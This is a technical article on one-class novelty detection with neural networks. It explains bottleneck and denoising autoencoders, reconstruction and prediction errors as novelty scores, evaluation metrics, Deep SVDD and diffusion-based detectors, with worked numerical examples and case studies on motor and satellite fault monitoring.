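# One-class novelty detection with autoencoders and recurrent networks

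## Learning from normal examples alone

One-class novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input differs from a set of normal examples, using a model built only from those examples. The models covered here are neural networks that learn either to reproduce normal inputs or to predict the next item in a normal sequence. A large error on a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Engineers use such detectors on machines, and researchers have tried them on documents, sound recordings and software agents that meet situations absent from their training.

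Learning from normal examples alone is useful for monitoring a machine that has never broken down. In the mid-1990s, a team at Siemens was designing a cheap monitor to warn operators of coming failures in electric induction motors. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, by Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, explains that operators would connect the monitor to a working motor, and that it would have to recognise that motor's first failure without any recorded example of a failure from it.

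The team first tried using fault examples from one motor to diagnose another. They ran a laboratory motor in four conditions: healthy, out of balance, with a broken rotor bar, and with a hole in the outer race of a bearing. They then trained ordinary classification networks to tell the conditions apart from the spectrum of the supply current, which lists the signal's strength at each frequency. The networks were right 92 to 100% of the time on new recordings from the same motor, but only 25 to 55% of the time on a second motor. The 55% came from a version whose frequencies the team had chosen based on the physics of the faults. The team therefore stopped using fault examples and trained a separate model on each motor's healthy spectra.

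This problem is common because healthy measurements are easy to collect, while most of the ways a machine could fail have never happened to it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the wider field, reports the same problem for novel classes in general, which training sets often lack, sample badly or define poorly.

### How the one-class setting differs from its neighbours

*One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) defines the setting as one in which every training example belongs to a single class and the detector must judge whether a new input belongs to that class too. A two-class classifier has examples of both classes and places a boundary between them. TU Delft's introductory page, *One-class Classification*, uses apples and pears to show how this boundary can fail. A classifier can separate the two fruits well and still label an object that resembles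 neither as a pear, because the object falls on the pear side of the boundary. A one-class detector needs a boundary that surrounds the normal data.

One-class novelty detection differs from finding outliers in a mixed dataset, where normal and abnormal items sit together without labels. In the one-class setting, someone has already judged the training data to be normal, which is why Perera and colleagues count it as supervised learning even though the abnormal class is missing. If a few faulty spectra get into the healthy set by mistake, the model will learn to treat them as healthy.

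In open-set recognition, a classifier must assign each input to one of several known classes or reject it as belonging to none, so with C known classes it needs C + 1 boundaries. One-class classification is the extreme case, with a single known class, so the classifier only has to decide whether an input belongs to it.

The terminology is inconsistent. Salehi (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, notes that researchers studied several of these problems independently although the concepts overlap. Surveys that try to distinguish the terms disagree. With horses as the normal class, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) an outlier, and a new breed of horse a novelty. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*,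 define a novel input as one that falls into no training category. By that definition, the zebra is the novelty and the new breed is not, because it is still a horse.

Yang and colleagues draw a useful distinction between semantic shift, where an input differs in meaning, as a cat differs from a hot dog, and covariate shift, where it keeps its meaning but differs in appearance, as a sketch of a hot dog differs from a photograph. They also observe that people who speak of anomalies tend to suspect an error or fraud, while those who speak of novelties may simply want to learn from them.

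Here, "novelty detection" means deciding whether a new input differs from the normal data, in any field and for any reason. "Normal data" means the training examples, which someone has assumed to show conditions that should raise no alarm. An "out-of-distribution" situation is one outside the range on which an agent or model was trained. A "domain shift" is a change in recording or operating conditions that alters the data although nothing is wrong.

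### Networks, errors and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, and the next layer takes the outputs as its inputs. To set the weights, a training program feeds in an example, measures the error of the output, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. After many repetitions, the error on the training examples is small.

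An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. Older papers, including the Siemens one, call it an autoassociator. The training is useful only if the network cannot simply copy its input. The Siemens network could not, because it had about 320 inputs and outputs and only 20 units between them. Those 20 values form the code, and an autoencoder whose code has fewer numbers than its input is called a bottleneck autoencoder. To rebuild 320 values from 20, the network has to exploit regularities in the healthy spectra. If two frequencies always rise together in a healthy motor, the code can represent both with one number, but it then cannot represent well a fault that raises only one of them. A denoising autoencoder cannot simply copy its input either, because it receives a corrupted version and must restore the original.

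The reconstruction error is the distance between the input x and the output x̂, usually measured as the sum of squared differences, ‖x − x̂‖². For an input of (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and an output of (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), the error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05.

In sequential data, the order of the items carries information. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step from the new item and the previous state. It can use this state to forecast the next item, and the prediction error is the distance between the forecast and the actual item. Other kinds of model can also use forecasts to represent normality. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities*, which grew out of work on unusual vibration signatures in jet engines, proposed doing this with a neural network predictor trained on normal examples.

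Either error can serve as a novelty score, a number that is higher the less an input resembles the normal data. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody must choose. The Siemens prototype used a cautious threshold, classifying a motor as bad only when more than five of its last ten averaged spectra scored more than five standard deviations above the mean score of the training set.

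### Measuring a detector

In this hypothetical example, a tester gives a detector 1,000 inputs, 40 of them novel, and counts the results at one threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Normal inputs | 48 | 912 | 960 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (30 of 78, or 38%). Recall is the share of novel inputs that raise an alarm (30 of 40, or 75%). The F-measure, or F-score, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.51. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm (48 of 960, or 5%). Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 96% of the inputs, compared with 94.2% for this one.

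Precision depends heavily on how rare novel inputs are. If the same detector were tested on the same 960 normal inputs but only 4 novel ones, it would catch 3 of them and raise 48 false alarms, for a precision of about 6%. Recall and the false-positive rate would not change. A detector that looks good on a test set with many faults can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a machine that almost never has a fault.

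All these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random novel input scores above a random normal one. For example, if three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two novel ones score 0.4 and 0.9, the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the inputs, so a high value doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good threshold in advance.

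Readers who compare papers should check which class counts as positive. The definitions above treat novel inputs as positive, but Yang and colleagues describe evaluations that treat normal inputs as positive. With the normal class as positive, the same table gives a precision of 99%, a recall of 95% and an F-measure of 0.97 instead of 0.51, even though the detector raises the same alarms. AUROC stays the same if the score is reversed along with the labels.

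### Two early uses of novelty

Industrial users hesitated to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. Bishop (1994) addressed this concern in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors. He investigated how an input's degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty.

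He tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes one method, which takes gamma-ray readings along several lines through the pipe and trains a network to work out from them how the three substances are arranged and how much of each there is. The arrangements vary widely, and a network given readings from one that was absent from its training will still output a set of fractions, which may look plausible even though they are worthless.

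Bishop used novelty to check another network's answer, but autoassociator work of the same period used it to classify examples directly. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, presented Hippo, a system that trained an autoassociator on the positive examples of a problem and classified new examples by how well it reconstructed them. The work drew partly on Gluck and Myers's earlier model of the hippocampus as an autoassociator that compresses stimuli and detects new ones. Petsche's team independently developed a similar detector.

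A later paper on the approach, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes the underlying idea that a new instance must be positive if the network generalises to it and negative if it doesn't. Both are empirical claims, and a useful alarm depends on two more.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a one-class detector of this kind comes down to the following.

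1. The model has low error on new normal inputs.
2. The model has high error on novel inputs.
3. The inputs that the model finds novel are the ones that matter for the task.
4. A threshold set from normal data separates the two.

If all four hold, an alarm is informative and silence is reassuring. They can fail separately.

Training directly targets a weaker form of premise 1, which is low error on the normal inputs in the training set. Whether error is also low on new normal inputs depends on how much of the range of normal behavior the training set covers. A healthy motor's current changes with its load, so the Siemens team recorded their first two motors under ten different loads.

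Nothing in training enforces premise 2. Training lowers the error on normal data, but the error on other data depends on the network's structure. A network that learned to copy any input would satisfy premise 1 perfectly and be useless for detecting novelty. In the laboratory, Petsche and colleagues did find larger errors on faulty motors than on healthy ones. Averaging eleven consecutive spectra before scoring separated the two more clearly than scoring single spectra did.

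Standard benchmarks tend to make premise 3 easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers train on one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and count the other nine as novel. They have decided beforehand that every other digit matters, so the premise is true by construction. In a working motor, the premise can fail. An unfamiliar load can produce an unfamiliar spectrum when nothing is wrong, and a serious fault may change the current only slightly.

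The Siemens field trial installed monitors at an oil refinery, in a testing laboratory and on an office building's ventilation system, but had only one real event for evaluating the detector. At one of the sites, a filter on the inlet to a water pump clogged, and the average daily score rose from less than one standard deviation above the training average to more than twenty. The operators would certainly have wanted to know about the clog, but the fault was in the pump's water supply, not in the motor. The detector could not tell the two apart because its score measures only how unfamiliar the data is.

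Premise 4 is a stronger assumption than premises 1 and 2 combined. Errors on novel inputs may be generally higher than errors on normal ones but still overlap with them, or there may be a gap between the two whose location can't be inferred from normal data. With enough fresh normal recordings, an engineer can estimate how often a given threshold will cause a false alarm, but not how many faults it will miss.

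## Reconstruction error in a bottleneck autoencoder

Whether premises 1 and 2 hold for a bottleneck autoencoder depends largely on the width of its code and the outputs its decoder can produce. The encoder f maps an input x of n numbers to a code z = f(x) of p numbers, where p is smaller than n. The decoder g maps the code to an output x̂ = g(z) of n numbers. In the Siemens motor monitor, n was about 320 and p was 20.

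In the simplest version, each function is a single layer:

z = σ(Bx + b)

x̂ = Az + a

B and A are matrices of weights, and b and a are lists of added constants called biases. The function σ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number u into one between 0 and 1. Autoencoders for images usually have more layers, and Perera and colleagues describe decoders that roughly mirror their encoders, but the objective is the same. Given N normal examples, training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared error:

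E = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

After training, the weights stay fixed. To score a new input, the detector passes it through the encoder and the decoder and computes s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖². Some detectors take the square root, which changes the threshold but not the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

### Why the code has to be narrow

The decoder's output depends only on the code, so if the code is a single number, the possible outputs form a curve in n-dimensional space, and if it is two numbers, they form a surface. The reconstruction error for any input is therefore at least the squared distance from the input to the nearest point on that curve or surface.

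Training lowers the error by moving the surface closer to the normal examples. A smooth 20-dimensional surface can pass close to thousands of spectra in a 320-dimensional space only if the spectra have a lot in common. If all 320 values varied independently, any such surface would be far from most of the examples. When training succeeds, an input far from the surface must have a high error, but a novel input close to the surface may have a low one.

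### The linear case

If σ leaves its input unchanged and the data have a mean of zero, the biases are unnecessary and the network computes x̂ = ABx. Baldi and Hornik showed in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989) that the best possible product AB is the orthogonal projection onto the first p principal components of the training data. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. These components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it.

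The result follows from Pythagoras's theorem. An orthogonal projection P splits each input x into a part it keeps, Px, and a part it discards, x − Px, with ‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖². Because the average of ‖x‖² over the training data is fixed, the projection that discards the least keeps the most variation. The remaining training error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the discarded components. A new input's score is its squared distance from the subspace spanned by the kept components.

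The weights are not unique, because multiplying A by an invertible matrix C and B by the inverse of C leaves the product AB unchanged. The units of the code therefore need not correspond to separate principal components. Baldi and Hornik suggest that this is why earlier simulations, in which the work seemed evenly spread over the hidden units, had not revealed the connection to principal components.

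They also showed that training cannot get trapped in a local minimum, a setting that is worse than the best one but better than all those nearby. Apart from the best setting, every point where the error is flat is a saddle point, from which some direction still leads down. Baldi noted separately that saddle points with lower errors are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. If training stalled at one, the network would keep a less important component in place of a more important one, and would give high novelty scores to ordinary variation along the component it dropped.

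Suppose two sensors always agree, so every normal reading has the form (t, t), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first principal component is the diagonal line through these points. An autoencoder that encodes each input as the single number z = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and decodes it as (z, z) projects the input onto that line. The normal reading (0.6, 0.6) has the code 0.6 and an error of zero. The input (1, −1) has the code 0 and the output (0, 0), so its squared error is 1² + (−1)² = 2. Both values are within the normal range, so an alarm that checked each sensor separately would miss this input. In general, the squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which is also zero for (5, 5), although neither sensor ever read above 1 in training.

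The code z = x₁, decoded in the same way, also reproduces every normal reading perfectly, but it gives (1, −1) the output (1, 1) and an error of 4. Points that lie exactly on a line do not determine the network's output for points off the line. Baldi and Hornik's uniqueness result assumes that the data vary at least slightly in every direction, which measurement noise normally ensures. With a little equal and independent noise in both sensors, the projection onto the diagonal is the only optimum.

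### Codes that are too wide or too narrow

For the same two sensors, a code of zero or two numbers has the wrong width. With no code, the decoder can do no better than always output the mean of the training data, (0, 0), and with two numbers the network can copy its input.

| Squared error for | No code | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6), normal | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), normal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
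| (1, −1), novel | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the one-number code separates the novel input from both normal inputs. Without a code, the error measures distance from the mean, so the normal input (1, 1) scores as high as the novel one.

The right width for real data is not known beforehand. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) call choosing it the main difficulty of using autoencoders for this task, because the number of dimensions in which the data vary is often hard to estimate. Training error does not help with the choice either. In the linear case, each additional unit removes another eigenvalue from the error, so picking the width with the lowest training error would produce a network that copies every input.

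### Curved surfaces

Many regularities are nonlinear. Suppose that the second sensor always reads the square of the first, so that normal readings are (t, t²), again with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mean is (0, 1/3) and the first principal component is horizontal. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore outputs (x₁, 1/3), with the mean added back. It gives the normal reading (1, 1) an error of 0.44 and the novel input (0, 1/3) an error of zero, although the novel input should have the larger error.

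A nonlinear decoder can fit a curve to the normal readings. If the code is z = x₁ and the output is (z, z²), every normal reading has an error of zero and the point (0, 1/3) has an error of 0.11.

Nonlinear networks lose some of the guarantees of the linear case. The error may not equal the squared distance to the surface, because the encoder need not choose the best code for an unfamiliar input. For (0, 1), this network outputs (0, 0), with an error of 1, although the nearest points on the curve are at a squared distance of 0.75. Baldi and Hornik thought that it would be more difficult to extend their results rigorously to sigmoid units.

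The width of the code also limits a nonlinear network less strictly than a linear one. A sufficiently flexible decoder could reach a very low training error with a one-number code by winding a single curve through every training example, however scattered. New normal inputs and novel inputs would both fall between the loops of this curve, so reconstruction error might not distinguish them. Designers therefore have to limit the flexibility of the encoder and decoder as well as the width of the code, for example by penalizing large weights during training.

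### How other one-class scores differ

Reconstruction error measures how badly the network reproduces an input, not how rare the input is. A density model estimates the probability density p(x) of the normal data and can use −log p(x) as its score. Kernel density estimation, for example, places a small bump of probability on each training example and adds the bumps. In the two-sensor example, such a model would give (5, 5) a very high score because no training example is near it. It would also give a fairly high score to a normal but rare reading, which an autoencoder might reproduce perfectly. Ruff and colleagues say that kernel density estimation often fails when the data have many dimensions.

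A one-class support vector machine (SVM) finds a boundary without estimating how the density varies inside it. Its kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, implicitly places each input at a point φ(x) in a new space. There, the SVM finds the flat boundary that separates most of the training examples from the origin by the widest margin. An input is novel if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ < ρ, where w sets the boundary's direction and ρ its position. In practice, the detector adds up the input's weighted similarities to some of the training examples and compares the total with ρ. A setting ν between 0 and 1 caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. This gives the method a built-in threshold, but ν does not indicate how many novel inputs will fall inside.

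Support vector data description (SVDD) instead encloses the examples in the smallest possible sphere, and with the widely used Gaussian kernel it is equivalent to the one-class SVM. Khan and Madden's *One-Class Classification: Taxonomy of Study and Review of Techniques* reports Campbell and Bennett's objection that both methods depend heavily on the origin, which acts as an assumption about where abnormal examples lie. Another drawback is that, according to Ruff and colleagues, computation grows at least quadratically with the number of training examples unless an approximation is used.

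#### Distance to a centre in a learned code

Perera and colleagues say that a good code for one-class work should be descriptive, meaning that different classes get different codes, and compact, meaning that members of the same class get similar codes. Principal components are descriptive but not necessarily compact. The two-sensor code has the same weakness, since it spreads the normal readings over the whole range from −1 to 1.

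Ruff and colleagues trained for compactness directly. Their method, Deep SVDD, has an encoder h but no decoder, and it pulls the codes of the normal examples towards a fixed centre c. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the simpler of its two versions minimises

(1/N) Σ ‖h(xᵢ) − c‖²

and then scores a new input by ‖h(x) − c‖². Nothing in this objective requires the code to contain enough information to rebuild the input. The hope is that the network can bring the normal examples together only by finding what they have in common.

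However, an easier way to minimise it is to output c for every input. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that certain designs allow it. If training can adjust the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero, which makes its output constant, and the centre can move to that constant. Collapse is still possible with a fixed centre if a hidden layer has biases. With its weights at zero, the layer outputs a constant that depends only on its biases, and the later layers can turn that constant into c.

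Their remedy was to remove the biases and fix c at the average output of the untrained network on some of the training data. They also warned against units with bounded outputs, such as sigmoids, because these can get stuck near their maximum for all inputs and then behave like a bias.

The trivial solution for a bottleneck autoencoder is to copy its input. A constant output, the trivial solution for Deep SVDD, would leave all the variation in the data as reconstruction error. An autoencoder that copies gives every input a score of zero, as a collapsed Deep SVDD network does.

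### Early tests

When Japkowicz and colleagues presented Hippo in 1995, the standard way to learn a class was from both positive and negative examples. They compared Hippo with C4.5, a program that builds a decision tree to classify examples through a series of tests on their features. C4.5 learns those tests from labelled examples of both kinds, whereas Hippo needs very few negative examples or none.

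Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts*, tested how code width affects the detection of a real fault. Their data came from Tsubasa, a Japanese satellite that tested commercial components in orbit. Each time step had 17 readings, including temperatures, voltages and currents. They trained on the first 600 steps from two days in July 2003 and tested on the remaining 365, which contained a known fault near step 960. They compared an autoencoder with one layer of sigmoid units to linear principal component analysis (PCA) and kernel PCA, which finds principal components after a nonlinear transformation of the data.

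With six components or units, linear PCA and the autoencoder performed equally well. Both showed a clear rise in error near step 930. The paper treats this rise as the fault but does not explain the difference of 30 steps. With 17 components, linear PCA could copy all 17 readings, so its errors fell below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the level of rounding error, and the fault disappeared from the score.

The autoencoder with 17 units did not fail in this way. Its error on normal steps fell, and the fault stood out more clearly than before. This network had no bottleneck to keep it from copying its readings. Sakurada and Yairi instead credit its larger set of features and the penalty on large weights. The penalty probably matters because a sigmoid is close to a straight line only for small inputs. To copy its readings, the network would have to shrink them in the encoder and then use large weights to enlarge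 them again in the decoder.

Kernel PCA also registered the fault, but with 30 components its reconstruction error jumped at step 600, where the training data ended, more than 300 steps before the fault. This jump violated premise 1 of the argument. Sakurada and Yairi attribute it to overfitting, which means that the model had fitted details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

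The test involved one fault on one satellite, and the results are plots of the error over time, not detection and false-alarm rates. The plots show clearly that a linear model with too many components is useless for detection, but they give no reason to prefer the nonlinear model at six dimensions. *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, a second paper from the same year, makes a stronger case for nonlinearity. In it, Sakurada and Yairi added artificial data from the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions loop chaotically around two centres. They report that autoencoders detected subtle anomalies that linear PCA missed, and that denoising training further improved the autoencoders' accuracy.

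## What denoising training changes

A denoising autoencoder has the same encoder, decoder and squared error as a bottleneck autoencoder, but its training input differs from its training target.

1. Take a normal example x.
2. Corrupt it at random to get x̃. With Gaussian noise, x̃ = x + ε, where each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².
3. Pass x̃ through the network to get the output r(x̃) = g(f(x̃)).
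4. Adjust the weights to lower ‖r(x̃) − x‖², the squared distance to the clean original.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, generated a new corrupted copy of each example every time they used it in training. They intended the code as a starting point for classifiers, not as a novelty detector. They noted that others had trained networks to remove noise as early as 1987.

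### A wide code that does not copy

A network that copies its input outputs x̃, which differs from x by the noise. For an input of n numbers, its average loss is nσ². However wide the code is, the network can lower this loss only by using regularities in the normal data to remove some of the noise.

In the example of two sensors that always agree, a two-number code let the network copy even the novel input (1, −1). If independent noise with σ² = 0.01 is added to each sensor during training, copying gives an average loss of 0.02. The best linear network still has a two-number code, but it averages the two noisy readings, multiplies the average by 0.985 and outputs the result for both sensors. This reduces the loss to about 0.0099. Given (1, −1), the network no longer copies the input but outputs (0, 0), with an error of 2. For the normal reading (0.6, 0.6), the error is only 0.0002.

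Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that for small σ the denoising loss is approximately the average of

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖²

where the second term adds up the squares of all the rates at which an output changes with an input. Copying makes the first term zero and the second nσ². The network can lower the total by responding less to changes that never occur in normal data, while still responding to the changes that distinguish one normal example from another.

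The simplest novelty score is ‖x − r(x)‖², computed on the clean test input. Vincent and colleagues also corrupted inputs only during training and applied the trained encoder to clean ones. Houston, Glavin and Madden (2020) write in *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis* that Marchi and colleagues built a denoising detector for household sounds and reported better results than earlier methods. Other detectors corrupt the test input as well, which can change the score a lot.

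### What the residual measures

Many different originals could have produced the same noisy input x̃. The output that minimises the expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x̃, written E[x | x̃]. A network that always gave this output would be an ideal denoiser.

With Gaussian noise, this average has a simple form. Let p be the density of the normal data and G the density of the noise. The density of the noisy data is then

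p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) G(x̃ − x) dx

The gradient of a function points in the direction in which it rises fastest, and its length is the steepness. Because the gradient of G(x̃ − x) with respect to x̃ is G(x̃ − x)(x − x̃)/σ², the gradient of the noisy density is

∇p_σ(x̃) = (1/σ²) ∫ p(x) G(x̃ − x)(x − x̃) dx

Dividing both sides by p_σ(x̃) turns the left side into the gradient of log p_σ. On the right, it turns the integral into the average of x − x̃ over the possible originals:

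∇ log p_σ(x̃) = (E[x | x̃] − x̃)/σ²

The ideal denoiser is therefore

r*(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

The ideal denoiser moves each input toward higher density by adding σ² times the gradient of the noisy data's log density, where σ² is the noise variance. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this Tweedie's formula. In 2011, Vincent connected denoising to this gradient for networks whose output is built from the gradient of an explicit density model. Alain and Bengio extended the result to any sufficiently flexible network and showed that as σ shrinks, the density of the clean data can replace that of the noisy data.

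Suppose the normal data are single numbers from N(0, 4), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the added noise has variance σ² = 1. The noisy data then follow N(0, 5). Their log density is −x²/10 plus a constant, and its slope is −x/5, so the ideal denoiser outputs x − x/5 = 0.8x. For a clean input, the residual (the input minus the output) is 0.2x and the squared error is 0.04x². Since x² averages 4 in the normal data, the average normal error is 0.16. At x = 10, five standard deviations from the mean, the error is 4, or 25 times the normal average. A bottleneck autoencoder that kept this direction would give zero error both for the normal data and at x = 10.

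The same calculation applies separately to each principal component of normally distributed data. If the variance along a component is λ, the ideal denoiser multiplies the input's value along it by λ/(λ + σ²). With σ² = 1, it keeps 99% of the value along a component with variance 100 and 1% along one with variance 0.01. A linear bottleneck keeps each component in full or drops it, depending on the code width, whereas the denoiser's cutoff is gradual and set by the noise level.

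Corrupting the test input adds the noise that the denoiser fails to remove to the reconstruction error. In the N(0, 4) example, the expected error becomes 0.04x² + 0.64. It averages 0.8 on normal inputs and is 4.64 at x = 10, so the ratio of the second to the first falls from 25 to just under 6. Averaging over many random corruptions keeps the ranking of inputs the same, but scores from a single corruption overlap more.

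### A flat spot between two groups

In that example, the density falls and the error rises steadily with distance from the mean. When the normal data form separate groups, the error does not always rise as the density falls.

Suppose that every normal value is either −3 or +3, with equal probability, and that σ = 1. A noisy input x̃ is more likely to have come from the nearer value, and the weighted average works out as

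r*(x̃) = 3 tanh(3x̃)

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so this denoiser sends almost every input to a point very close to −3 or +3. But at exactly 0, the pulls toward −3 and +3 cancel, so the output and the error are both 0, even though no normal value lies within three units of this point.

The residual measures the slope of the log density, not its height, and the slope is zero at a local minimum as well as at a local maximum. *Representation Learning* (2012) therefore concludes that low reconstruction error cannot be equated with high estimated probability. Even an ideal denoiser has zero residual at the midpoint, so more data or better training would not remove the problem.

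Alain and Bengio found the same effect in a trained network. They trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral and plotted r(x) − x as arrows across the plane. The arrows pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral. They were very short on the arms and also halfway between them, where the direction had to reverse.

Corrupting the test input can help detect the midpoint as novel, because the noise pushes it to one side and the denoiser then moves it farther away. The table gives the ideal denoiser's squared error in the two-group example, averaged over many random corruptions for the noisy inputs.

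| Squared error at | Clean input, σ = 1 | Noisy input, σ = 1 | Noisy input, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, normal | 0.00 | 0.04 | 7.2 |
| 0, novel | 0.00 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

With σ = 1, corruption makes a useless score very good. With σ = 6, the noise is so strong that the denoiser can barely distinguish which group an input came from, so its output stays closer to the middle and the novel input gets the lower error.

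### Choosing the noise

The noise level σ has to suit the data, but the training loss is a poor guide for choosing it, as it is for the width of a bottleneck. Adding less noise can always reduce the loss, since even a network that copies its noisy input has a loss of only nσ².

Too much noise blurs the density the network learns. In the two-group example with σ = 6, the noisy data form a single hump centred on 0, and the ideal denoiser moves a clean normal value of 3 to 0.73. Too little noise leaves most of the space without training inputs. With σ = 0.1, the point 0 is 30 standard deviations from either group, so no training input would come near it and the network's output there would depend on its architecture and starting weights. Alain and Bengio describe both problems. For data between about −1.5 and 1.5 in each dimension, they settled on σ = 0.1 after trying various values.

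The second problem limits how far the formula can be trusted, because training pushes a network towards the ideal denoiser only where noisy examples fall. In the N(0, 4) example, about eight noisy inputs in a million lie beyond ±10. The ideal denoiser would give an error of 4 at x = 10, but a trained network would largely be extrapolating there. One of Alain and Bengio's networks moved points correctly near the spiral but not farther away. They also said they had trained their spiral model several times and shown two of the most visually appealing results.

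In the two-sensor example, the error on a novel input can depend heavily on how the denoiser extrapolates. An ideal denoiser would never output a reading above 1, because no normal reading exceeds 1. For the novel input (5, 5), it would output almost exactly (1, 1), with an error of about 32. The best linear denoiser outputs (4.93, 4.93), with an error of 0.01. A flexible network could produce either output, or a different one, because no noisy training input is anywhere near (5, 5).

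The type and amount of corruption also affect which broken regularities will raise a detector's score. Vincent and colleagues tested masking noise, which sets a random share of the inputs to zero, and salt-and-pepper noise, which instead sets them to their lowest or highest possible value. To restore a masked value, the network has to infer it from the other inputs. If two inputs are nearly identical and only one is masked, the network can use the other and ignore every wider regularity. Vincent and colleagues say that corrupting a larger share of the inputs prevents this. With masking, the ideal output under squared error is still the average of the possible originals, but the gradient formula no longer applies because it relies on Gaussian noise.

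### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels rather than one, ranging from almost no noise to almost pure noise, with the level supplied as an extra input. Engineers mostly use these models to generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

*Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual way to detect novelty with a diffusion model. The model, trained on normal data, converts a test input into a normal-looking version, and the difference between the two is the novelty score. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) applies this to images of single cells. The detector adds noise to an image up to a chosen step, removes it over the same number of steps, and averages the squared difference between the original and the result.

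The choice of step is a compromise. If the noise is too weak, the novel feature remains in the output. If it is too strong, the ordinary details of the input also disappear, and a normal input is reconstructed as a different normal example, with a large error. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes removing the anomaly while preserving the rest of the structure as a key challenge. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) says that detectors generally use fairly weak noise so that some of the input's features remain.

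Removing noise over many steps is slow, so some detectors use a single step. Many diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean input. For the ideal model, the predicted noise is (x̃ − r*(x̃))/σ, which equals −σ ∇ log p_σ(x̃), so at a fixed σ its size is also proportional to the slope of the log density. *FirstDiff* (2026) scores multivariate time series from the first noise prediction, without reconstructing the input. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025) adds one step of noise and applies a threshold to the squared size of the predicted noise. It argues that without this step, the prediction would be the same for every input and therefore useless. This argument does not rule out giving clean inputs to an ordinary denoising autoencoder, because its weights remain set for the noise level used in training.

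#### Results on images

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared diffusion detectors on four collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). They used each collection as the normal data with each of the other three as novel, giving 12 pairs. DDPM-OOD, a reconstruction detector that combines errors from several noise levels, did very well on some pairs. Its AUROC was 0.992 with faces as normal and house numbers as novel. It was only 0.618 with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as novel, and 0.462, slightly worse than chance, with those two reversed.

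An inequality from Shoushtari and colleagues shows that a denoiser trained on normal data does worse on novel inputs than one trained on the novel data would. They argued that denoising error must therefore be larger on average on novel inputs than on normal ones, but the inequality does not compare error on the two kinds of input.

Javid and colleagues make that comparison. They split the difference between the average novel error and the average normal error into two terms:

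- how much harder the novel data are to denoise than the normal data, when each has its own ideal denoiser
- the extra error from using the normal data's denoiser on the novel data

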